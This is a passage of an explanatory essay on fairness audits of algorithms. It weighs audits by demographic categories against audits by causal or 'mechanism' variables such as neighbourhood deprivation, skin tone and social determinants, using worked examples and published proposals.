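# Auditing algorithms by the causes of disparities instead of by demographic categories

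## Demographic audits and the proposal to look at causes instead

A fairness audit checks whether an algorithm's decisions or mistakes fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others. Auditors run these checks on software that screens job applicants, sets loan terms, estimates medical risk or helps judges decide on bail. Most auditors sort people by a demographic category, such as race, ethnicity or sex (called a sensitive attribute in technical papers), and compare results across the groups. They look for disparities, which are differences between groups in outcomes or error rates, whatever the cause and whether or not they are unjust.

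Some researchers want auditors to look at mechanism variables, which are measured variables that lie closer to the cause of a disparity than a demographic category does. Examples include the deprivation of a person's neighbourhood, the pigmentation of their skin, the dialect they speak and their access to a doctor. Some versions of the proposal are more radical than others, and an argument for one version may not support another.

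### What a demographic audit compares

According to *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), an audit can certify the groups for which disparities are statistically insignificant and flag the groups for which they exceed a tolerable threshold. Everyday practice is cruder. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes a practitioner picking a metric, computing it as a single number on a test set and comparing it with a fixed threshold.

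New York City made a version of this routine a legal duty. Since July 2023, employers there may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Under *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* of the Rules of the City of New York, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each category (the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward) and an impact ratio (that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected category). The categories are sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. That is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. New York employers must publish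 a summary of the audit, but the law requires no particular action on the results, as the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms in its *AEDT FAQ*.

These ratios can be unreliable when groups are small or data is missing. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. Ferrara finds that in small intersecting groups, standard metrics often flag violations that are essentially noise. Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 of the New York audits and found that the tools could often be in breach of the four-fifths rule once one allows for applicants whose race or sex was not recorded.

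Selection rates also don't show whether decisions were right, so auditors compare error rates as well. Demographic parity requires the rate of positive decisions to be the same in every group. Equal opportunity requires the algorithm to find the same share, in every group, of the people who truly have the condition or qualification in question. The textbook chapter *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, from Stanford MSE 125, suggests equal opportunity for a test that screens for a treatable disease, where the worst mistake is missing someone who is ill.

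Whether an audit finds a disparity can depend on the metric it uses. The same chapter recomputes the figures for COMPAS, a score that judges in Broward County, Florida, used to estimate defendants' risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated 58% of Black defendants and 33% of White defendants as medium or high risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, it wrongly gave that rating to 42% of Black and 22% of White defendants. But among all defendants rated medium or high risk, 65% of Black and 60% of White defendants reoffended, so the rating indicated a similar risk in both groups.

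None of these numbers shows where a gap comes from, and some gaps arise even when a rule treats every group the same. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 Americans and applied the same screening threshold, a 1.5% risk, to everyone. The policy missed 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. More White patients had risks near or below the threshold, so the policy missed more of their cases. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* argues that comparing error rates is more informative when there is no reason to expect the task to be harder for one group, as in transcribing speech.

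### A causal graph with three boxes

Explaining why a gap exists requires a way to write down one's assumptions. The usual tool is a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables its author assumes affect which others.

A causal diagram might have three variables: a person's demographic group, the area they live in, and whether doctors catch a disease early. An arrow runs from group to area because housing history has steered groups into different places. Another runs from area to early detection because areas differ in clinics and transport. Area is therefore a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another. A third arrow runs directly from group to early detection. It stands for anything that makes two neighbours fare differently because of their group, such as a doctor who takes one group's symptoms less seriously.

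A postcode would be attached to the middle box as a proxy, a variable that stands in for another because the two are correlated. The postcode itself doesn't affect anyone's health. Tang, London and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that a government can improve the school funding or air quality in a postcode, but not the postcode itself.

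Researchers disagree about whether causal graphs should include arrows from group membership to other variables. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) do not treat group membership as a direct cause of anything in their graphs. They use two-headed arrows to represent some unobserved factor that differs between groups. Other researchers include arrows from group membership and use them to define counterfactual fairness (the decision would have been the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different) or to divide a gap among the causal paths that produce it.

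### Two groups in two areas

Suppose 2,000 people have the same disease, and an algorithm helps doctors decide whom to test. Group A has 800 members in a poor area and 200 in a rich one. Group B has 300 in the poor area and 700 in the rich one. Doctors catch the disease early in 60% of cases in the poor area and 90% in the rich area, regardless of the patient's group.

In group A, doctors catch 480 cases early in the poor area and 180 in the rich one, or 66% of the group's 1,000 cases. In group B, they catch 180 and 630, or 81%. An auditor who compares the groups therefore reports a failure of equal opportunity, while one who compares the areas reports that doctors catch 60% of cases early in the poor area and 90% in the rich one. Both reports are correct, but they suggest different repairs.

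Suppose the health service acts on the group audit and diagnoses 150 more cases early in group A, all in the poor area. Group A's early diagnosis rate rises to 81%, and the group audit now shows no problem. But the rate for the 300 members of group B in the poor area is still 60%, with 120 of them diagnosed late, while the rate for their neighbours in group A is 79%. Tang and colleagues analyse a similar pattern in a model of college admissions with a rich and a poor region, where a quota for one group can work against poor-region applicants outside that group.

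So far the area audit looks like the better guide. To add the curved arrow, we can return to the original figures and lower group A's rate by 10 points in both areas, to 50% and 80%, while leaving group B's rates unchanged.

| Version of the example | Group A | Group B | Poor area | Rich area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates for both groups in each area | 66% | 81% | 60% | 90% |
| 150 more early cases found in group A, all in the poor area | 81% | 81% | 74% | 90% |
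| Group A's rate 10 points lower in both areas | 56% | 81% | 53% | 88% |

In the area audit, the share of cases caught falls from 60% to about 53% in the poor area and from 90% to about 88% in the rich one. An auditor who saw only these figures would conclude that care had worsened slightly in both areas, and more so in the poor one, and would have no reason to suspect a penalty on group A. The group audit shows the harm, at 56% for group A against 81% for the other group, but it cannot identify the source either. It would give the same result if doctors caught 46% of cases in the poor area and 96% in the rich one, with no penalty on anyone.

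Breaking the figures down by both area and group shows that group B has the higher figure in each area. In the poor area, the figures are 50% for group A and 60% for group B, and in the rich area they are 80% and 90%. To produce that table, an auditor needs to know both where people live and which group they belong to.

### Adding, explaining, replacing

The mildest form of the proposal keeps the demographic audit and adds variables for possible causes. *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (2023) compared false-positive rates in predictions of 30-day readmission for intensive-care patients, first by race, age and gender, and then by social conditions. It found a disparity between quartiles of one social measure, the share of workers who commute by public transport, and suggested that patients in the top quartile may have trouble reaching care because they lack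 a car. This is still a hypothesis, but a comparison by race or gender alone probably would not have led to it.

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) takes the additive approach further, with an audit procedure that covers race and ethnicity, sex, age and 12 social conditions. Adding categories leaves fewer people in each cell. The two-area example needs four cells, the smallest holding 200 people. Five racial categories, two sexes and ten bands of neighbourhood deprivation would need a hundred cells, and many would be as small as the one with 17 applicants in New York's example.

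A more ambitious form uses mechanism variables to explain a gap that the group audit has already found. Suk (2026) argues in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* that comparing error rates can detect a disparity but cannot uncover its mechanism, even with unlimited data. Pfohl and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion on statistical grounds. When data faithfully reflect an unequal world, even the best possible predictor will usually perform differently across groups, so they advise auditors to keep the group comparison, state their causal assumptions and reweight the groups to make them comparable. In the two-area example, giving group A the same mix of areas as group B eliminates the 15-point gap in the version without a penalty and leaves a 10-point gap in the version with one.

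Identifying the causes of a gap does not settle whether it is fair. Cook and colleagues (2018), a team of current and former Uber employees and outside economists, found that women driving for Uber earned 7% less per active hour than men. They traced the whole difference to where people drove, how much experience they had and how fast they drove, and saw no discrimination in it. The textbook chapter *A broader view of discrimination* disputes that interpretation, though not the figures. Women had less experience because they left the platform far more often than men, and the study did not examine whether harassment by riders drove them away. The chapter still describes the breakdown as useful because it suggests remedies that both sides could accept, such as easier reporting of harassment and warnings for drivers who speed.

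Explanations can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Roy and colleagues built synthetic patient data in which they knew the true source of each disparity, then tested a diagnostic meant to identify it. The diagnostic shifts the columns that stand in for social disadvantage toward the average of a reference group. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. But when the researchers gave it the wrong columns, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was the source, and it produced no warning. The true source is unknown in real patient records, so an auditor who picked the wrong columns would have little to alert them to the mistake.

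The radical form drops demographic categories and audits by mechanism variables alone. The version of the example without a penalty shows its appeal, because an area audit leads directly to all 440 people in the poor area whose disease doctors caught late, including the 120 in group B. A comparison of outcomes across levels of area deprivation, which Tang and colleagues call Social Determinant Parity, could supplement the group audit or replace it. Replacing it is safe only if people who share the mechanism variable have similar outcomes regardless of group, and testing that requires the demographic labels that the radical form would discard.

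### Causes in society and causes in development

Researchers who speak of the "root cause" of a disparity may mean a condition of the world, such as underfunded schools, distant clinics or segregated housing, or they may mean a decision somebody made while building the system. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) calls the first historical bias and names several kinds of bias that enter during development. Representation bias comes from how developers sample people. Measurement bias comes from the features and labels they choose, which are often proxies for what they want to know. Bias can also enter when developers combine distinct populations in one model or evaluate the model on unsuitable data.

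In the two-area example, the 60% rate in the poor area might reflect either a shortage of clinics or an algorithm trained mostly on patients from the rich area. The area audit gives the same number either way, but the remedy is more clinics in the first case and better training data in the second.

Disparities between groups don't always come from sampling, though it is the first cause that comes to mind. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) examines software that outlines structures in medical images and performs unequally across age groups. Retraining the model on equal numbers from each age group, 349 apiece, had no meaningful effect on the bias, so an auditor who had looked only at the make-up of the training set would have recommended an ineffective fix. When an age-balanced model was trained on biased labels,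 the bias grew.

The two kinds of cause often overlap in the labels used to train a model. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues could identify who in their survey data had diabetes from a blood test given to everyone or from a past diagnosis by a doctor. A model trained only on doctors' diagnoses underestimated risk for every group, and most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Unequal access to doctors is probably part of the reason, since people who rarely see a doctor are less likely to be diagnosed. That inequality is a social problem, but it affected the model through the choice of label, which developers can change without waiting for access to improve.

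Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023; reprinted in Black and Stoyanovich's course reader *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*) use "root cause" to mean a source of harm in how a system was developed. They want teams to search the whole chain of design choices, from problem framing to deployment, before adjusting a model's outputs to satisfy a metric. They report that graduate students with a background in machine learning struggled to identify where in the chain a given harm had arisen.

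### Using a category in a model and using it to check one

Replacing race in an audit is different from removing race from a model, though the two are easy to confuse. A demographic category has two possible uses, and either is possible without the other. A model can use the category as an input when it computes its predictions, and an auditor can group the finished predictions by category to see how different people fared.

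Removing the group label from a model's inputs does not remove the disparity. Stanford MSE 125 simulates 5,000 people in two groups and compares a model that has the group label with one that has only a proxy resembling a zip code. The gap between the groups' average predictions was 10.5 percentage points with the label and 14.7 without it. A regulator who read only the second model's list of inputs would have missed this gap. The comparison is a little unfair, because the second model also lost a direct measure of the trait that drives the outcome.

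When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues left race and ethnicity out of a model of diabetes risk, it underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. It gave a hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient a risk of about 1.15%, below the threshold for screening, although the true rate among Asian patients with that score was close to 2%. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a test likely to benefit them, and about 9% of White patients would have had one they were better off without. The researchers acknowledge reasons to leave race out of medical formulas, including the risk of encouraging belief in innate racial differences. They advise checking the estimates for each group whether or not race is included, because there is no other way to see what harm that choice does.

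A case from lending shows this separation in practice. In 2020 the lender Upstart agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the law firm Relman Colfax to an investigation of its credit model. Black, Naidu and colleagues report that the investigators found a legally relevant difference in approval rates between Black and White applicants, then looked for a less discriminatory model. The investigators ruled out techniques that use race inside the model, apparently because they feared breaking anti-discrimination law. Instead, they tried different sets of inputs and used race only to measure the disparity that each version produced. They found a fairer but somewhat less accurate model, but by then Upstart had switched to a new one.

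The same separation between prediction and auditing applies to mechanism variables. The Area Deprivation Index (ADI) ranks US neighbourhoods by socioeconomic disadvantage, with higher scores meaning more deprivation. A hospital can add ADI to a risk model as a predictor, which may improve the predictions but doesn't show whether the model misses more sick people in deprived neighbourhoods. To find out, an auditor has to break down the results by ADI, which is possible even if the model never used it.

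## Published proposals for replacing or adding to demographic categories

The investigators of Upstart's credit model kept race out of the model and used it only to measure disparities. Benthall and Haynes (2019) argue in *Racial categories in machine learning* that even this use has a drawback. In their view, a system that ignores race learns from the records of an unequal society and carries the inequality into the loans, jobs or bail decisions it influences. But using racial statistics to correct the inequality treats race, a label that governments used to rank people, as a plain fact about each person, which helps keep the label in force.

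Demographic labels are less reliable than they look in a dataset. In 1922 the US Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he was not Caucasian. A year later it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, whom it accepted as Caucasian, because he was not white. Labels in modern data can be just as unclear. The race labels in the COMPAS data came from the Broward County Sheriff's Office. For *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) asked Jeff Larson, one of the journalists whose analysis made COMPAS famous, how the county had assigned them, but he did not know.

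Benthall and Haynes explain the persistence of racial inequality as a cycle. People sort one another into racial categories by appearance, ancestry and signs of class. Institutions then segregate them by category in housing, schools and work. The segregated groups get different opportunities and end up with different outcomes, which make the categories look like real differences between kinds of people, so the sorting continues. They admit that this is a simplification drawn from a survey of sociology. They think system designers should address the segregation by identifying segregated groups from data other than racial categories and making sure that an algorithm treats those groups alike.

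### Finding segregated groups without racial labels

Sociologists usually measure segregation with the dissimilarity index. For each small area, or tract, they take its share of all the city's white residents and its share of all the Black residents, and find the difference. Half the sum of those differences, ignoring signs, is the index. It runs from 0, when both groups are spread in the same proportions, to 1, when they never share a tract. But nobody can compute it without first labelling people by race, so Benthall and Haynes propose a different procedure:

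1. Describe each person by a list of ones and zeros for features that bear on appearance, class and national origin.
2. Add up the lists of everyone in a tract and normalise the total. Dividing by the number of residents, for instance, turns each entry into a share, such as the 30% of residents who have dark skin.
3. Put the tracts together in a table and compute its first principal component, which is the weighted combination of features along which the tracts differ most.
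4. Apply the same weights to each person's own list to get a score, and cut the scores at a threshold to form two groups.

A developer can then use these groups wherever a fairness correction requires a sensitive attribute, for example by adjusting a model until both groups have the same rate of positive decisions. The groups would reflect a particular city's segregation and change as the city changed, unlike census categories, which are the same everywhere. Benthall and Haynes did not implement or test the procedure.

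The tracts may differ most in something other than race. In a hypothetical city with four tracts of equal size, dark-skinned people make up 30%, 30%, 70% and 70% of the residents, and people on low incomes make up 10%, 90%, 10% and 90%. Skin colour and income are uncorrelated across the tracts, and income varies more (a variance of 0.16 against 0.04), so the first principal component is income alone. The threshold therefore splits the city into people with low incomes and everyone else. If skin colour and income are also unrelated within each tract, half of each group is dark-skinned. A lender's penalty on dark skin would then add nothing to the gap between the groups, even though the city is segregated by skin colour, with a dissimilarity index of 0.4.

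Skin colour and poverty are correlated in real American cities, so the component would probably blend the two and might track race quite well. But the result depends on the data as well as the city. If five columns in the table all recorded skin colour, their combined variance would be 0.2, and the component would switch from income to skin colour. Whoever chooses the columns therefore has considerable influence over which groups emerge.

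Small minorities are at a particular disadvantage. A group that makes up 5% of a city and lives entirely in one of twenty tracts is as segregated as a group can be, but the variance of its share across the tracts is only about 0.05. A trait that half the city has, with shares of 20% in some tracts and 80% in the others, is less segregated but has a variance of 0.09, so the first component would give it more weight.

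Benthall and Haynes also sketch a version for social networks, which are also a source of information in *Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (Liu, Do and colleagues, 2023). The Benthall and Haynes version adds together the two lists of features for each pair of connected people and computes the principal components of the sums. The difficulty is worse here. If a share p of people have a trait, counting each person once per connection, and r measures how strongly people connect with others like themselves, from 0 for random mixing to 1 for complete separation, then the variance of the sums is 2p(1 − p)(1 + r). This variance is 0.5 for a trait that half of people have and that has no effect on who knows whom, but only 0.36 for a trait that a tenth of people have and that completely determines who knows whom. The procedure as sketched could therefore pick the trait with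 no segregation.

Benthall and Haynes foresaw that the components might not match race. They suggest collecting racial labels for some population and measuring how well the components recover them. They would also welcome some mismatches, since a component that fits no recognised category might reveal a form of discrimination that nobody has named. But a mismatch could just as well mean that the procedure has missed racial inequality, and an auditor could only find out by checking how racial groups fare. Benthall and Haynes defend the radical form of the proposal, in which other groups replace race in the correction. They hope to do without racial labels, but their test requires them.

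### Why Hanna and colleagues would keep race

Hanna and colleagues agree that fairness researchers have said little about where racial statistics come from, and that this silence has entrenched the categories. They also like the idea of a measure designed for one specific inequality. But they think replacing race with race-like groups would be a grave error.

Their main reason is that people still sort one another by race, and institutions act on the result, even though societies made race up. In the four-tract city, if a lender reacts to skin colour and the auditor's groups follow income, the auditor is measuring the wrong thing. Benthall and Haynes could answer that better features would fix this case, but they would need to know that the lender reacts to skin colour before choosing them.

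Hanna and colleagues also doubt that a measure of residential segregation applies to courts, schools or employers, where race works in other ways. They describe the method as limited to physical space, which overlooks the version based on social networks. But that version is not much better as a guide to what happens at a sentencing hearing.

Their last objection is that people will treat the new groups as race anyway. Geneticists warn that genetic ancestry is not race, but customers of home DNA tests treat it as race. Benthall and Haynes describe an even closer case in their own paper. Facebook once let advertisers target people by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from the pages and posts they engaged with. The company insisted that this was not race and that it did not collect users' race. The news organisation ProPublica found that advertisers could use the feature to keep housing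 adverts from Black, Hispanic and Asian American users, and Facebook withdrew it. Groups inferred from appearance, class and ancestry would resemble race at least as closely and be as easy to misuse.

Hanna and colleagues instead want researchers to use race more carefully. They treat it as several measurements, including how people identify themselves, how others see them and what they look like, and ask researchers to choose the one that suits the process under study. Auditors of police stops, for instance, would need to know what race the officer took the driver to be, which may differ from the driver's own answer on a census form. This proposal combines the additive and explanatory forms, because race stays in the audit and researchers study the processes that turn it into unequal outcomes.

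### Dropping racial labels by default

Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Categorization of Race in ML is a Flawed Premise* that machine-learning researchers should, by default, replace racial categories with the traits that drive discrimination in each setting, such as skin tone, facial features, spoken language and nationality. Doh's doctoral thesis, *Faces in the Machine*, sets out the argument at length.

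One complaint is that researchers use whatever categories their dataset already contains. Doh reviews 78 papers on fairness or bias from two leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of the 45 that discussed fairness between groups, 29 used racial categories, all taken from existing datasets. Most of the popular datasets follow US census categories, which fit Europe poorly. EU data-protection law restricts the collection of racial data, and many European governments instead record nationality, the language spoken at home or parents' country of birth. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that no single criterion can determine a person's ethnic origin.

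Other evidence suggests that inconsistency is as much a problem as American influence. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) counted 14 racial classification schemes in the fairness literature and found no evidence that researchers deferred to the census. The most common scheme, used in 11 papers, divided people into Black and white. These findings are compatible with American influence if the datasets start with something like census categories and researchers then merge them as they please. Either way, two audits that both report results "by race" may not be comparable. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) describes a related problem in computer vision, where categories based on geography can put people who look East Asian into a group defined as something other than East Asian.

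Doh and colleagues give special attention to people of mixed race, whom every available scheme handles badly. Some datasets force them to pick one race. Others group them all as "mixed" or "other", which puts someone with Asian and White parents in the same category as someone with Black and Hispanic parents. Giving every combination of five basic categories its own label would require 31 labels. Letting people have several labels is more accurate, but most fairness methods cannot handle overlapping groups. The size of the mixed group also depends heavily on the questionnaire. It rose from 2.9% of US census respondents in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020, and the thesis attributes most of the rise to changes in the survey's design and processing, so an auditor who compared the group's results across those years would mostly be comparing different sets of people.

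In a cruder example, Doh asked two image generators for 30 pictures each of "a mixed-race person" and got mostly medium brown skin and curly hair. On a scale where identical images score 1, the pictures from Stable Diffusion had an average similarity of 0.87 and those from Midjourney 0.83, compared with 0.79 for photographs of 88 people who described themselves as multiracial. The sample is small. The stereotypes are a reason not to use such generated pictures as test data, but they have little bearing on whether an audit of a lender should record race.

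Doh and colleagues propose an alternative based on constitutive features, a term they borrow from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann for the attributes that make up a social category such as race in a given place. An auditor of Swiss recruitment, for instance, might use applicants' language, nationality and name. Doh and colleagues think there is no true race behind such attributes to estimate, and that auditors should study the attributes themselves instead of treating them as proxies, as is usual.

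Several proposals apply to tabular data. The economist Rose proposed a "race function" for research on discrimination. It converts each combination of attributes into percentages of perceived races. For example, a certain surname, accent and skin tone might be converted to 70% Black and 30% Hispanic. This is more flexible than a single label, but it still relies on racial categories. Another proposal, multicalibration, checks that predictions are right on average within a very large number of overlapping groups. It can work without racial labels, but somebody has to choose the attributes that define the groups. And because the check treats every subgroup alike, it can't give more weight to those that suffer discrimination.

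For images, Doh and colleagues think that skin tone improves on race but isn't enough alone, because people also judge race by the nose, lips, eyes and hair. One of their tests suggests that perceived race can also distort judgements of skin tone. Doh showed two AI models a pair of composite male faces, one averaged from Black men and the other from White men. Human viewers tend to see one face as darker even though both are equally bright. Google's Gemini 2.0 called one darker in all ten trials, and ChatGPT did so in eight of ten. If raters or software make the same mistake when they label a dataset, the skin-tone labels already contain a judgement about race. An auditor who wants a variable closer to the cause would do better to measure skin with an instrument than to ask someone how dark a face looks.

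Facial traits are a sensible choice when a person or program reacts to faces, but a poor one when a gap comes from something like inherited wealth, which need not vary with facial traits. The proposal partly allows for this by asking researchers to choose traits afresh for each setting, together with the affected communities, starting when the project defines its problem. This may well produce better choices, but it also makes audits slower and harder to compare with each other.

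Members of marginalised groups might object that racial categories are too useful to lose. In the 1990s some American civil-rights groups opposed letting census respondents tick more than one race because they feared the change would weaken them politically, even though they did not believe in biological races. Doh and colleagues accept that using racial categories strategically is legitimate and sometimes necessary, but they object when outsiders with power impose the categories or assume that they apply everywhere. An earlier chapter of the thesis uses racial categories to show how image generators stereotype people. Doh defends this choice on the grounds that exposing a stereotype about Asian people requires asking for pictures of Asian people.

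By that reasoning, ordinary audits have a strong claim to an exception too. If doctors or landlords treat people differently because they see them as Black, an auditor needs some record of who they see as Black. Doh also reports a warning from the public-health researchers Braveman and Parker Dominguez that abandoning the term "race" has not led to routine monitoring of the groups that racism affects. The position is therefore replacement by default, with exceptions, and much depends on how many exceptions there are. The paper leaves that number open, asking for critical discussion and justification in each case.

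### What works for race may not work for sex

All these proposals were written with race in mind. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, examines what happens when researchers treat race, gender, age and disability as if they were the same kind of thing. Many technical papers define a sensitive attribute A, add "e.g., race or gender" in brackets, and never specify which one it is. Wang argues that anyone who applies a method designed for one of these dimensions to another should explain why it still makes sense.

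One benchmark applies each of 16 stereotypes, such as the idea that women should not work in science and technology, to every group. It therefore includes the statement that Asians should not work in science and technology, which is close to the opposite of the usual stereotype. Another benchmark tests language models for discrimination against people over 60, although the main US law against age discrimination in employment protects people from the age of 40. Wang also cites studies in which hate-speech detectors designed for particular groups outperformed generic ones.

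The choice of mechanism variables affects which disparities an audit can detect. American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race, as Wang notes, but not by gender, so differences between areas can account for part of a racial gap but very little of a gap between men and women. A hospital that replaced all its demographic comparisons with a comparison by neighbourhood might still notice some of the harm to Black patients, but would probably miss a failure to diagnose heart disease in women.

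Wang illustrates the approach with a chatbot that teaches introductory algebra. For gender, the main concern is equal treatment. For race, some differences in treatment might help, because research has found that word problems suited to pupils' language and culture can improve their learning. For age, the developer has to keep the content suitable for teenagers without talking down to adults. The most important variable may be learning ability, which standard fairness audits rarely include. Sexual orientation and marital status probably don't matter much.

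Choosing groups this way also helps with the problem of tiny cells, because an auditor who has a reason for each comparison needs far fewer of them than one who crosses every available variable. But a company auditing itself could find reasons to leave out the comparisons that would embarrass it. Wang suggests consulting the law and the history of discrimination in the field, which would limit that freedom. New York's hiring rule goes further by fixing the categories in advance, but it uses the same ones for every job.

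Wang does not propose replacing demographic categories and thinks common measures are often fine. Wage comparisons are one such measure, and applying them to disability could draw attention to a group that researchers have neglected. Wang's argument fits best as a proposal to add to those categories, on the condition that whatever an auditor adds should suit the particular kind of discrimination at issue.

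### Variables that belong to places

Tang and colleagues define a social determinant as a variable that describes the context in which people live or operate, is not an attribute of any specific individual, and directly influences the attributes of individuals. Race does not qualify because it is an attribute of a person, and zip code does not qualify because it is only a label for an area and influences nobody. School funding does qualify. Their table of examples also includes the racial composition of a zip code, which is surprising given their aim of looking beyond race.

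Racial composition describes a context rather than any single resident, but its direct influence is doubtful. A high proportion of Black residents does not give anyone asthma. If asthma is more common in such an area, the cause may be a bus depot the city built there or damp housing that landlords neglect. An auditor would want to measure these conditions, and racial composition is only a proxy for them, much like a zip code.

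But institutions sometimes react to composition itself. If a valuer marks down houses because most people in the street are Black, every owner there loses wealth, including the white ones, and composition is part of the cause. "Directly" is also hard to apply, since anyone can split an arrow in a causal graph by adding another step. School funding affects pupils through teachers and books, but that is no reason to disqualify it. The verdict on racial composition seems right where an auditor can name an institution that responds to it, and wrong where composition only summarizes other conditions that nobody has measured.

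The paper's own eight-step procedure for checking variables supports the same conclusion. The auditor must name a concrete mechanism that connects the variable with policy, institutional practice or the allocation of resources, and check how strongly the variable correlates with sensitive attributes across areas. If the correlation is too high, the auditor must make the variable coarser, remove or replace it, or explicitly justify keeping it. Racial composition always fails this check, because the proportion of Black residents in an area correlates perfectly with itself. The auditor can keep it only with a justification, such as evidence about the valuer.

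The check is meant to prevent what Tang and colleagues call proxy laundering, in which someone adopts a social variable as a lawful stand-in for a protected attribute. They want auditors to use social determinants only to compare contexts, and would forbid their use in decisions about individuals unless someone documents a clear reason. An area's racial composition would be especially imprecise for such decisions, since it is the same for everyone who lives there.

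The procedure would also rule out Benthall and Haynes's groups. It allows only contexts whose boundaries somebody else has drawn, such as school districts or counties, and excludes clusters derived from the features of individuals. This protects against groups that arise by accident from the choice of columns, as in the four-tract city. But official boundaries can be arbitrary or even manipulated, so Tang and colleagues ask auditors to repeat the analysis with different boundaries and see whether the conclusions hold.

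Researchers often lack the data to apply these proposals. Adult, a standard benchmark drawn from census records of income, contains no addresses. Folktables, a package that builds similar tasks from newer census data, keeps them in only one task, which predicts travel time. Researchers removed locations from another benchmark, Communities and Crime, during processing.

### Two objections that Tang and colleagues answer

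Tang and colleagues want to find the conditions that create different social settings, including differences within one demographic group and burdens that several groups share. A sceptic might regard a social determinant as just another sensitive attribute, so that an auditor can replace race with neighbourhood deprivation, and a developer can handle differences between neighbourhoods with domain adaptation, a family of methods for making a model work across different populations. Tang and colleagues reply that these methods still define unfairness by individual identity and treat the setting as a nuisance to remove.

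The sceptic is right that Social Determinant Parity has the same mathematical form as demographic parity, with levels of deprivation in place of races, and the same software could compute both. The reply is more convincing about remedies, because a health service can change some of the conditions that make an area deprived but can't change a patient's race. If patients in poor areas get late diagnoses, it can open a clinic there. Adjusting the algorithm until the areas have equal scores would leave those patients just as far from the nearest clinic.

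Researchers who work with causal graphs might raise another objection, that the effects of race already include the effects of neighbourhoods. An arrow from race to education can stand for everything that happens in between, or the graph can show school funding as a mediator. Tang and colleagues answer that changing race in such a model is not the same as changing the underlying conditions, and cannot show what changing those conditions would do.

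The earlier two-area example supports them. Suppose half of each group lived in the poor area and half in the rich one, with the same early-diagnosis rates as before, 60% and 90%, regardless of group. Doctors would then catch 75% of cases early in both groups. Group membership would have no effect, but the poor area's rate would still be 30 percentage points lower. An analysis that starts from group differences would give auditors no reason to compare the areas.

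Tang and colleagues are less persuasive about graphs that show social conditions as mediators. They object that such graphs treat the conditions as fixed consequences of race, when a government could change them. But a researcher can use a causal graph to ask what would happen if school funding rose, so the objection applies only to the choices of researchers who don't ask. Tang and colleagues concede this in an appendix, where they see no conflict in principle between their approach and causal approaches to fairness and expect the two to work together.

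They also argue that race is not a plausible cause of environmental conditions. A person's race does not alter the air in a neighbourhood, but it can affect where that person lives, and therefore the air they breathe, as when a landlord turns away Black tenants. An auditor's data usually records the air quality at each person's address, so in that data air quality can depend on race.

Their best argument against existing causal methods is that people affect one another. If an agency raises one resident's income, it slightly changes the neighbourhood's average income, and so the conditions in which everyone else there lives. Most causal methods assume that treating one person has no effect on others. People and their neighbourhoods also shape each other, a loop that the usual graphs of individual attributes cannot represent. Adding another mediator to the graph would not solve either problem.

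Despite the talk of moving beyond sensitive attributes, Tang and colleagues defend adding to demographic categories rather than replacing them, and they hope the additions will help explain disparities. They say researchers should use all the information available. One step of their procedure reports ordinary fairness violations between demographic groups separately for each kind of area, much like the breakdown by area and group in the two-area example.

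## Philosophical arguments about groups, causes and injustice

All these proposals assume that an auditor can distinguish a demographic category from the conditions that come with it. Some philosophers doubt this because they think schooling, dress or neighbourhood can be part of what race or sex is. If so, an auditor who replaces race with a list of its supposed effects has only described race in more detail. Other philosophers ask which comparisons an auditor has moral reason to make, and whether a gap between groups matters in a way that a gap between individuals does not.

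### When a feature is part of a category

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) starts from a common textbook case. In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to those with many applicants per place. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this as a causal graph with two routes from sex to admission, one direct and one through the choice of department, and treats the direct route as intentional discrimination. A researcher can measure this route by imagining that everyone applies to the mathematics department, and comparing admissions when every form is marked "male" with admissions when every form is marked "female".

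This exercise assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that one could change without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think modularity fails for social categories, and they use religion as an analogy. Belief in the Pope's infallibility is arguably part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, much as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make a molecule water. They call this relation constitutive, unlike the causal relation when a rock breaks a window, where the two things are separate and one event comes before the other. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and remain a Catholic, but if all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a temple, a modular graph would imply that being Catholic still meant the same thing and still had all its other effects, which is hard to believe.

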